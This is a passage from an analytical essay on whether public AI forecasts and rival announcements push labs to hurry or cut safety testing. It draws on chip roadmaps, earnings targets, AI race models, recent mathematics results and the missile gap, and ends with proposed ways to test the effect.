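As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the period in which METR found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast begins in October 2025. OpenAI announced its goals that same month, but the timing doesn't show that the announcement caused the speedup. METR attributes the speedup to AI helping with the research, an explanation that doesn't depend on the announcement. However, outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) treats as most informative.

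OpenAI still says it is making strong progress toward March 2028. But on the day it announced the intern, Pachocki, its chief scientist, published an essay in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs agreed on safety standards. He probably wouldn't have written that if he felt bound by a public date.

### How chipmakers turned a forecast into a schedule

The semiconductor industry provides a longer record, since its companies published dates for future chips for more than two decades. In 1975 Gordon Moore slowed his forecast from a doubling of components every year to a doubling every two years. For a long time each chipmaker followed this trend on its own. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in chip sales, and in 1987 American chipmakers and the federal government set up a joint research organization, SEMATECH.

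In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, brought together nearly 200 engineers and scientists to plan the next fifteen years. The resulting roadmap listed future generations of chips, the year each should arrive, and the machines and materials needed to make them. Later editions marked in red the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. In 1999 the roadmap became international, with European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies taking part.

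A forecast became a schedule because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. Each generation required machines to print smaller patterns, light-sensitive coatings that worked in those machines, and equipment to inspect the results. A coating that was ready three years before the printing machine earned its maker nothing, so each supplier needed to know when the others would finish.

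A shared date could shorten a chipmaker's wait for its suppliers. Suppose a new generation of chips needs five suppliers, and each separately guesses when to be ready. If their guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, the last supplier will be ready, on average, about 14 months after the average date, and the chipmaker has to wait for it. If all five believe the same published date and can meet it, the chipmaker avoids that delay without anyone working harder.

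In 1996 Gordon Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", yet chipmakers moved faster than the industry's roadmap. The 1994 edition assumed that a new generation of chip technology would arrive every three years, roughly as in the past, but Intel soon began producing one every two years.

| Smallest feature, in thousandths of a millimeter | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Intel began production |
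|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | 2001 |
| 0.10 (0.09 at Intel) | 2007 | 2003 |

The comparison is rough, because the roadmap dated each generation by its first memory chips and Intel mainly made processors. Still, the industry clearly shortened its cycle from three years to about two.

People in the industry often say that chipmakers got ahead of the roadmap because they were trying to beat it. A chipmaker that only met the published date would have no advantage over its competitors, so it aimed to be a year early. Its competitors reasoned the same way, and suppliers had to be ready for whoever came first. If this explanation is right, the forecast was badly wrong because companies treated its dates as targets to beat.

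The roadmap's revisions fit this account. The 1994 edition dated the 0.13-micron generation to 2004, the 1997 edition to 2003, the 1999 edition to 2002 and the 2001 edition to 2001. By Hardt's method of comparing successive revisions, the strength of the response here is 1. Taken literally, this means that each time the roadmap made the date a year earlier, companies sped up by another year, and the process stopped only because the chips had arrived.

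But much else changed at the same time. Personal computers were selling extremely well in the 1990s, and Intel was fighting off competitors such as AMD. *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (Jorgenson, 2001) attributes the shorter cycle to stronger competition among chipmakers. The companies also wrote the roadmap themselves. When Intel's engineers knew a generation would be early, they could tell the committee, and the next edition would then have reflected Intel's plans instead of influencing them.

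Chipmakers all over the world read the roadmap, so there is no group that went without it to compare them with. I think it probably helped, because coordinating suppliers solves a real problem and the cycle shortened soon after the first editions. We don't know how much of the extra speed came from the roadmap and how much came from competition that would have happened anyway.

A schedule could not overcome every technical difficulty. Intel had planned to sell its 10-nanometer processors by about 2016 but didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. The industry published its last international roadmap in 2016, when companies were finding it harder and more expensive to keep shrinking chips in the old way.

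AI labs also depend on suppliers who must be ready at the same time. OpenAI's partners for its 30 gigawatts include chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD and cloud companies such as Oracle and Microsoft, and the chips can't run until their data center has electricity. But none of these companies can work out what to build from a goal like "an automated researcher by March 2028." The chip roadmap gave a lens maker the exact size of the pattern it had to print. A comparable plan for an AI supplier would specify the number of chips and megawatts needed by a certain month, and a lab can put that in a private contract without announcing any AI milestone.

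### Companies that have to hit a number every quarter

The best statistical evidence that managers aim at published forecasts comes from company earnings. Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast a listed company's earnings per share each quarter, and investors compare the result with the forecast. Because this happens at thousands of companies, researchers can look for patterns that a single case like OpenAI's can't show.

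*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser, 1999) compares the quarterly earnings reported by 5,387 American companies between 1974 and 1996 with analysts' forecasts. If managers ignored the forecasts, companies should miss them by one cent about as often as they beat them by one cent. Fewer companies than expected just missed, and more than expected met the forecast exactly or beat it by a cent.

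Results also clustered just above zero profit and just above the earnings of the same quarter a year before. Managers cared most about avoiding a loss and least about meeting the analysts' forecast, which suggests that a published forecast is one target among several. Companies that barely reached a threshold tended to do worse afterward than comparable companies whose results looked less suspicious, as one would expect if they had shifted earnings from later periods, for example by booking sales early.

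The clustering of earnings around forecasts doesn't prove that companies adjusted their earnings, because analysts may have adjusted their forecasts instead. Managers often hint to analysts that a quarter will be weak, the analysts lower their forecasts, and the company then beats those forecasts by a cent. An AI lab could likewise lower forecasts by talking down its next model.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 2005) gives more direct evidence that managers change real work to meet a target. It reports a survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with about 20 more. In the survey, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that cost the company some value. These answers are about hypothetical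 choices, but executives have little reason to say falsely that they would harm their own companies.

Most of the executives thought that meeting earnings targets helped support the share price. They also worried about their own reputations, since a manager who keeps missing them may have trouble finding another job. Many executives also own shares or options, so they lose money when the price falls.

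Jie He and Xuan Tian (2013), in *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage*, asked whether this pressure reduces innovation. Because analysts choose which companies to follow, which could skew a simple comparison of companies with many and few analysts, He and Tian studied companies that lost analysts when brokerages closed or merged for unrelated reasons. A company that lost one analyst this way went on to produce about 18% more patents over three years than a similar company that lost none.

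Patents are a crude measure of innovation, and the overall effect of analyst coverage is disputed. *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage* (Bing Guo, David Pérez-Castrillo and Anna Toldrà-Simats, 2019) found that companies covered by more analysts cut their own research but bought more innovative companies and invested in more start-ups, and that this later raised their patent output. Both studies still fit the survey, in which executives were willing to sacrifice internal research to meet a forecast.

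An AI lab with a near deadline risks taking people away from slower work. OpenAI's managers could have met the 2026 goal by concentrating on well-defined tasks and neglecting research judgment, which an automated researcher will need by 2028. METR found models weakest at judgment, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI made that choice, because labs find it easier to train models on tasks that a computer can check, with or without a deadline.

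Earnings forecasts also put much more pressure on managers than OpenAI's goals do. An earnings target is a number, accounting rules limit how a company can reach it, and auditors check the accounts at the end of the year. Investors can punish a miss within minutes. OpenAI's intern goal had no agreed measure or outside auditor, and when the deadline came the company had no publicly traded shares that could fall. Its managers therefore had less reason than a listed company's to distort their work to meet the date, or to hurry.

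Anthropic may now come under the older kind of pressure. It began selling shares to the public in November, so it has to report its results every quarter, and analysts will forecast them. If its managers behave like those in the survey, they may delay an expensive training run to meet a profit forecast. But investors bought its shares because they expect rapid growth, so they might punish a research delay more than a disappointing quarter.

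## Whether forecasts and announcements make rivals hurry

Google and Anthropic could see the date OpenAI announced for its automated researcher. A lab that expects a competitor to finish soon has a reason to finish sooner, and one way to save time is to test less. If the competitor does the same, both may end up with less safe AI and no better chance of winning.

### A race in which safety costs speed

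*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

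For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.8 and then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know.

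| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, while strong ones feel safe enough to be careful. The most capable team then always wins, so the winner can be reckless only if every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader instead chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, however capable the leader is. Two strong teams can easily be that close, which is why public knowledge nearly triples the risk in the table's second row.

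The paper's summary says that information increases the danger, but this isn't true of every comparison. The paper notes that full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge when teams are less hostile and capability matters less, as in the third row. In the row with five teams, roughly the number of leading American labs, learning about competitors makes almost no difference because the race is already so dangerous.

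A public forecast about a competitor would bring a lab that knows only its own capability closer to knowing everyone's. But a forecast can be wrong, unlike the information teams have in this model.

### When knowledge makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by making the chance of winning depend on the gap between two competitors' scores:

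chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". If *m* is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 raises that chance to 65% and a lead of 0.5 raises it to 95%.

Learning about a rival then makes competitors cut corners if they discover that they are close, but relax if they discover that they are far apart, because the leader feels safe and the laggard sees little point in taking risks. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At lower values, the race depends more on luck, so cutting corners gains too little to be worth the risk, and public knowledge is safer.

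*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which uses a related model, finds that a laggard may also hold back. If competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it won't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

The effect of a forecast depends partly on what kind of race the labs are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is another version of an existing one, because everyone knows how to turn resources into results. Much of AI is like this, since labs often improve a model by training a bigger one in a similar way. Labs are also close together in the race, which is when public knowledge does the most harm. A breakthrough that depends on an unexpected idea would be less decisive, and labs might then have less to fear from publishing their progress.

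### Twelve months with testing, or nine without

A simpler example shows what kind of forecast would make a lab hurry. Suppose a lab can finish a system in 12 months with full testing or in 9 months without it. Being first is worth 100, and skipping the tests brings an expected loss of 20 from accidents and lost trust. The lab thinks its rival is equally likely to finish at any time between month 6 and month 30.

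If the lab does its tests, it comes first whenever the rival finishes after month 12, which is 18 of the 24 possible months, or 75%. If it skips them, it comes first in 21 of the 24 months, or 87.5%. Skipping the tests therefore raises its chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points. That gain is worth 12.5, less than the 20 the lab loses by skipping them, so it does its tests.

| Rival's expected finish | First, with tests | First, without tests | Net value of hurrying |
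|---|---|---|---|
| Months 6 to 30 | 75% | 87.5% | −7.5 |
| Months 6 to 18 | 50% | 75% | +5 |
| Months 0 to 24 | 50% | 62.5% | −7.5 |
| Months 18 to 30 | 100% | 100% | −20 |

Now suppose a forecast leads the lab to believe that the rival will finish between months 6 and 18. The three months the lab can save by hurrying now cover a quarter of the range instead of an eighth, so hurrying is worth 25 and the lab skips its tests. If the forecast is months 18 to 30 instead, the lab expects to finish first whether or not it hurries, so it runs its tests.

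A forecast has to be precise as well as early to make this lab hurry. A forecast of months 0 to 24 has the same midpoint, month 12, as the one that made the lab hurry, but with this wider range the lab doesn't hurry. As long as the range includes months 9 to 12, the lab hurries only if the range is shorter than 15 months, because at 15 months the expected gain from hurrying, 3/15 of the prize, equals the cost of 20. Few public forecasts of AI are that precise, and most give a date for *any* lab to reach a milestone, so a lab can learn little from them about a particular competitor.

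The example leaves out the rival's response. Suppose two identical labs each have a 50% chance of finishing first if both do their tests or both hurry by skipping them, and a lab that hurries alone has a 75% chance. If the other lab does its tests, hurrying is worth 75 − 20 = 55, compared with 50 for testing. If the other lab hurries, hurrying is worth 50 − 20 = 30, compared with 25 for testing. Each lab is better off hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up with 30, when both would have had 50 if they had done their tests.

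### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Labs have sometimes reached the same publicly forecast milestone within days of each other. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six very hard problems. By early 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Users of the prediction market Manifold later traded on a similar question.

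In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six 2025 problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

The bets probably had little to do with this. Even Yudkowsky's 16% gave a lab no reason to think a competitor was about to win gold, whereas DeepMind's near miss showed everyone that gold was close. Mathematicians and AI researchers had also called the Olympiad a grand challenge for AI before Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their odds.

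Google's gold also can't have been a response to OpenAI's announcement, because Google's model had already attempted the problems. The contest's organizers chose the date, so a lab could hurry only its announcement. The labs were arguing over a couple of days' publicity. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said Google had waited because the organizers wanted the students to be recognized first. OpenAI said it had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organizer had asked.

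### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it immediately topped several rankings. On December 1, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". Press reports of the memo said that OpenAI would postpone work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health so more people could work on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

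This is good evidence that one lab's product changed another's priorities, though it probably didn't bring GPT-5.2 forward by much. Labs can't build a leading model from scratch in 23 days. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the code red had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week, and that the model had been in the works for many months. She had a reason to play down any rush, though. A company can still reassign staff and change launch dates in three weeks, and OpenAI did reassign staff in the memo.

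Altman had also warned staff before Gemini 3 came out to expect "rough vibes" as Google caught up. But OpenAI reportedly changed its priorities only after Google had released a product that OpenAI's customers could switch to. If a chief executive's own forecast about a competitor didn't lead to a code red, a stranger's forecast on a website seems even less likely to lead to one.

The race models don't describe this case well, because the race between products like ChatGPT has no single finish line. In the example with the 12-month lab, hurrying is pointless once the rival has finished, but OpenAI hurried in response to Google finishing, because a lab that loses customers in November can win them back in December.

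### A false rumor and a real proof

Rumors made OpenAI hurry in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. OpenAI then set an internal model to work on all the problems still open. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time.

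The model first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), so OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the group had a proof that the fluid can break down, and a computer had checked it within another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

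The rumor was wrong. It seems to have grown out of work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem without viscosity, not the Millennium problem itself. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. A false report that someone had solved a Millennium problem thus led OpenAI to solve one within a week, which is close to what Merton meant by a self-fulfilling prophecy.

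Altman confirmed that OpenAI was responding to rumors that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. He wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Few lab leaders have said so plainly that they started work on something because of what they believed about a competitor.

But OpenAI also gives a second reason, the new model's sudden jump in ability. It had been training the model only since August 28 and would surely have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumor may therefore have brought the proof forward by only days or weeks.

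The rumor may also have hinted at how to solve the problem. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method. OpenAI denies seeing their work, though it says it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI had given different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, including the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid, so the agents could have found that approach without a hint.

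Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried too. They had wanted to spend weeks turning their computer-generated proofs into readable papers, but they published what they had once the rumor was spreading and OpenAI had contacted them. Buckmaster apologized for the quality. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later. A computer had already checked the pair's main results, so hurrying made the papers harder to read but no less correct. A lab that cut safety testing to save the same few weeks might miss dangerous flaws in its model.

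### From OpenAI's October results to the Riemann proof

Two months later, Alpöge used work that OpenAI had published. Mowshowitz describes the timeline Alpöge gave when he announced the Riemann proof. It starts on October 6 with OpenAI's "Stepanov determinant" result and ends 41 days later, on November 16, with the finished proof. Sergei Stepanov had found a way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge calls his own argument a descendant of Stepanov's.

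OpenAI's release that day also included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof connected existing concepts in unexpected ways and needed no new ones. By October 19, number theorists had worked through the proof and begun to explain it. Anyone at a competing lab could have learned that existing ideas were enough to prove more than experts had thought.

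Claude had already tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis that summer, so Anthropic didn't get the idea from OpenAI, but it does seem to have got part of the method from them. A published method can bring a milestone forward even if nobody feels any pressure, because the next team has less left to work out. The 41 days are therefore better evidence that OpenAI helped a competitor than that it made one hurry.

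Alpöge didn't mention OpenAI either when he explained why he announced when he did. On the night he finished the proof, he asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, although Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. He called the timing "horrible" but said, "I just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He sounds more eager to share the result than worried about a competitor, but OpenAI had just released many results in the field, so he may have had the competition in mind too.

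Alpöge's announcement did hurry someone else's, but as at the Olympiad, it didn't speed up the mathematics. Alessandro Maria Masullo was still writing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months before. Williams reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's proof within hours of Alpöge's announcement. By Masullo's own account, the 940-page manuscript was far from ready.

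### Why a demonstration does more than a forecast

A lab that sees a competitor succeed learns that the task is possible, and may also learn how to do it. A forecast conveys only what the forecaster believes, and forecasters usually know less about AI models than the lab does.

Suppose an attempt on a famous problem would cost a lab $3 million and success would be worth $10 million. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30%, but the lab's researchers think it is 10%. If a competitor solves the problem with a similar model, the researchers might raise their estimate to 60% and start immediately. A rumor of success can have the same effect while people believe it, because it also implies that the task is possible. A forecast that someone will solve the problem in 2035, like Metaculus's for the Riemann hypothesis, might well lower their estimate.

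One team's success can also remove its rivals' reason to try. Being second to prove a theorem is worth much less than being first, and if the value of success falls from $10 million to $1 million, even a 60% chance doesn't justify spending $3 million. Demonstrations should therefore make rivals hurry most when something is left to win, such as customers, a stronger theorem or the next problem on the list. OpenAI's result on Navier–Stokes left room for a stronger one, which Buckmaster and Alpöge announced in November.

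A forecast could still matter if a lab had no better information about a competitor. American labs can try one another's products, hire one another's staff and hear the same gossip. Governments know much less about each other's secret projects, so a forecast could influence them more.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental nuclear missiles. By 1957 the US Air Force was privately estimating that the Soviets could have hundreds as early as 1959, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would decide they couldn't catch up, but they began building missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

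Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the build-up with their model, in which a competitor that thinks it is weak takes more risks. The Americans couldn't see the Soviet arsenal and thought they were behind. The researchers argue that the Americans might have held back if Khrushchev had been able to prove his boast.

The missile gap is weaker evidence that forecasts make rivals hurry than it seems. The estimate of Soviet missile numbers wasn't the only thing alarming Americans, since the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit that October. These showed that Soviet rockets worked, and the estimate added only how many there might be. President Eisenhower had also given the American missile program top priority in 1955, before the supposed gap became a public scare. And the Air Force had an interest in a high estimate because it wanted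 more missiles for itself.

The biggest difficulty is that the United States built more than 950 of its first 1,000 or so missiles after learning that the gap was imaginary. Perhaps the scare had created factories, contracts and campaign promises that were hard to cancel. John F. Kennedy had promised to close the gap when he ran for president in 1960. But the government kept building for years after the estimate collapsed, so it must have had other reasons as well. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of whether their builders skipped safety tests, which is what the model is about.

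Sputnik made the United States hurry more than the Soviet announcement of a planned satellite had. Both governments said publicly in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites, but the Americans made little use of the two years' warning, and Eisenhower didn't treat their program as urgent until after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded at the end of January, less than four months after the Soviets'.

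The atomic bomb is a better example of a country hurrying because of an estimate. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Nobody had yet demonstrated a bomb, and scientists' estimates of the uranium it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". His letter wasn't the only cause, since the United States spent heavily only after British and American physicists had worked out by 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

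By late 1944 the Americans had good evidence that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb. They carried on and tested their own in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about China in *Situational Awareness* is, like Einstein's letter, an estimate of what a secretive rival might soon do. The missile and bomb cases both suggest that a government that started a crash program because of such an estimate might not stop if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

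## How the effect could be tested, and how forecasters could limit it

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 1939 without Einstein's letter. But AI labs and forecasters publish far more than wartime governments did, and researchers could use those records to look for an effect of forecasts in at least four ways. No published study seems to have tried any of them on AI labs. The closest is a review for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It argues that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up AI, but its example is Moore's law.

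### Watching labs after a forecast appears

The simplest test is to check whether labs changed their behavior in the weeks after a forecast came out. Job advertisements, planned capital spending and launch dates are all public. If several labs had advertised unusually many research jobs in the month after *AI 2027* appeared, that would be some preliminary evidence of an effect.

The effect of a forecast is hard to isolate because forecasts tend to appear alongside the news that prompted them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that forecasts of when AGI will arrive shift around the release of new models, and do so similarly whether or not the public can download the model. A lab that starts hiring in the month of a competitor's release might be reacting to the forecast or to the release itself. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 major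 releases from five companies over roughly two years, so almost any forecast comes out within a few weeks of one.

A forecasting group could separate the effect of its forecast from the effect of news by finishing an update and then choosing its publication date at random from the next twelve weeks. This test would detect a rushed launch but probably miss a budget change, because a board that approves a bigger data center in response to a forecast may take months to do so and longer to announce it.

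### Launches just before a market settles

Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model settle at a stated hour at the end of the month. If labs care who wins, launches should cluster in the days before. The list of 29 releases is enough for a first test. If launches were spread evenly through the month, about seven of them would fall in its last week. Twelve or more would fall there by chance only about 2% of the time, so a count that high would suggest that the timing wasn't random.

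A researcher testing whether model launches cluster before forecast deadlines would have to decide how many days before the deadline to count before looking at the launch dates. A new model needs time to collect votes on Arena, so a lab that wanted to win might launch ten days before the deadline instead of two. But a researcher who tried every window would eventually find a cluster in one of them by chance.

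The main weakness is that launches may cluster at month-ends for other reasons, such as quarterly sales goals or conferences and holidays that come at fixed times of the year. To help separate these causes, researchers could compare launches before and after November 2024, when Kalshi's market on the best model opened, and check whether any clustering grew as traders put in more money. A cluster would still show only that labs had moved the launches of finished models by a few days.

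People do change outcomes to win bets when it is easy enough. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies very short bets on the price of an asset and finds signs that traders with these bets buy or sell the asset itself near settlement, to move the price that decides whether they win. The researchers could identify likely manipulators because the market records trades on a public ledger, under pseudonyms. No such ledger connects bets to a lab's launch decisions, and launching a model is much harder than trading cryptocurrency.

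### Benchmarks with and without a market

A heavily traded prediction market on a benchmark might lead labs to train models specifically for it. A researcher could test this by comparing benchmarks that have such a market with similar ones that don't, scoring every model on both the public questions and new, similar questions that no lab has seen. Training for a benchmark should raise scores more on the public questions than on the unseen ones. If markets encourage it, that gap should be larger on the benchmarks that have them.

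The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Benchmark | Gain on the public test | Gain on unseen questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a busy market | 30 points | 18 points | 12 points |
| Without a market | 26 points | 17 points | 9 points |

Even without a market, scores rose 9 points more on the public test than on unseen questions, presumably because labs like to advertise high scores. The extra targeting on the benchmark with a market is therefore (30 − 18) − (26 − 17) = 3 points. The unseen questions also give a rough check for acceleration. Models gained 18 points on them with a market and 17 without, so in this example the market was associated with hardly any extra ability.

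But the market might not have caused any of the 3 points, because forecasters tend to choose benchmarks that labs already care about. Suppose customers ask about one benchmark and ignore the other. Labs practice more for the popular one, and a forecasting site opens a market on it because people will want to trade. The calculation would then attribute to the market a difference that customer interest caused.

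Comparing the two benchmarks' scores from the year before the market opened can reveal this mistake. If the scores already differed by 3 points that year, the market probably had no effect. This check fails if labs and forecasters became interested in the benchmark at the same time, as they might after a famous result.

A forecasting site could run a better test by listing twenty suitable benchmarks and opening markets on ten of them at random, so that the labs' existing interests would be spread across both groups. But practice for one mathematics test probably helps with others, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

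Points also mean different things on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* measures how sharply scores rise with capability. If *α* is 1, a model that improves by one unit goes from 50% to 73% on a benchmark that matches its initial ability, but only from 88% to 95% on one that is two units below it. The same improvement adds 23 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other, so the choice of benchmarks could easily account for a difference of 3 points.

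Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If a lab's models do better on a benchmark than the formula predicts, the lab may be targeting it. Claude models, for example, beat the prediction on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that includes images. That is weak evidence of targeting, because Anthropic may simply want its models to be good at programming.

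They also compared benchmarks whose results labs report with ones labs don't report, and found no statistically significant evidence that labs optimized for the reported ones or published results selectively. This is the closest existing study to the comparison in the table, but it didn't look at betting markets. Google DeepMind funded it, and two of its five authors work there.

Much of the public data already exists. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses Epoch AI's archive to follow eight labs' best scores on 24 benchmarks over time. It would be harder to write unseen questions that match each benchmark and to get labs to let outsiders test their older models on those questions.

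### Internal plans and interviews

A lab's own documents might show why a manager changed a date, which statistics can't do. For example, if a revised schedule moved a training run from June to March and cited a new Metaculus forecast, that would be better evidence than any pattern in launch dates.

Labs rarely release such documents. The ones that come out through leaks or lawsuits are a biased sample, because somebody had a reason to make them public. Forecasts may have influenced a plan that doesn't mention them, since managers don't write down everything that persuaded them. A manager who wants a larger budget may also cite a forecast that had no influence on the decision.

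Staff can explain what the documents leave out. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had recently or formerly done so. The interviewers asked whether the researchers had read *AI 2027*, but that question did not cover whether it had changed anyone's plans.

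When asked whether a lab would release a model that could do AI research, interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors in 12 interviews, limited computing power in 10 and financial pressure in 10. We would expect these answers if forecasts mattered little, but interviewees had no particular reason to bring up forecasts when answering a question about releasing models.

The sample has limits too. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to talk, and 10 of those came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviewees from AI companies were research scientists, who may not know why an executive approved a data center. Researchers studying the effect of forecasts would need to interview the people who set budgets. Interviewers should also ask why a date moved before mentioning forecasts, because people who have just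 heard a theory may remember events in a way that fits it.

### What forecasters could change

Forecasters don't have to wait for the results of such studies before publishing more carefully, though every precaution costs them or their readers something.

Forecasters could settle forecasts with undisclosed test questions, which labs can't practice. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that organizations outside the labs keep under strict access controls, as well as tests that change every month. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. If a hidden test had as many errors as FrontierMath did, a prediction market might pay the wrong traders without anyone noticing.

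Forecasting a **range of dates** may hurry labs less than forecasting a single year. In the earlier example, a lab skipped its safety tests only if it could predict fairly precisely when its rival would finish. Sarma and colleagues want planners to prepare for several scenarios rather than optimize around one estimate.

But a range of 2027 to 2040 also gives officials who would rather do nothing an excuse to wait, and readers may remember only one year from it anyway. A forecaster who widens a range beyond what she believes to keep people calm is also misstating her forecast.

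Forecasters could make their forecasts conditional on what people do. Instead of publishing a 60% chance of a dangerous capability by 2028, they could publish 60% if governments do nothing and 25% if governments require outside testing. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't tell them what their own choices would change. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, recommends conditional wording because people who trust a gloomy forecast that sounds inevitable may give up or take what they can for themselves, and so help to bring it about. The paper also suggests showing several scenarios side by side.

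Conditional forecasts can't be fully tested because only one of the conditions will occur. If governments do nothing, nobody will find out whether 25% was right, so the forecaster can be careless or dishonest about that number at no risk.

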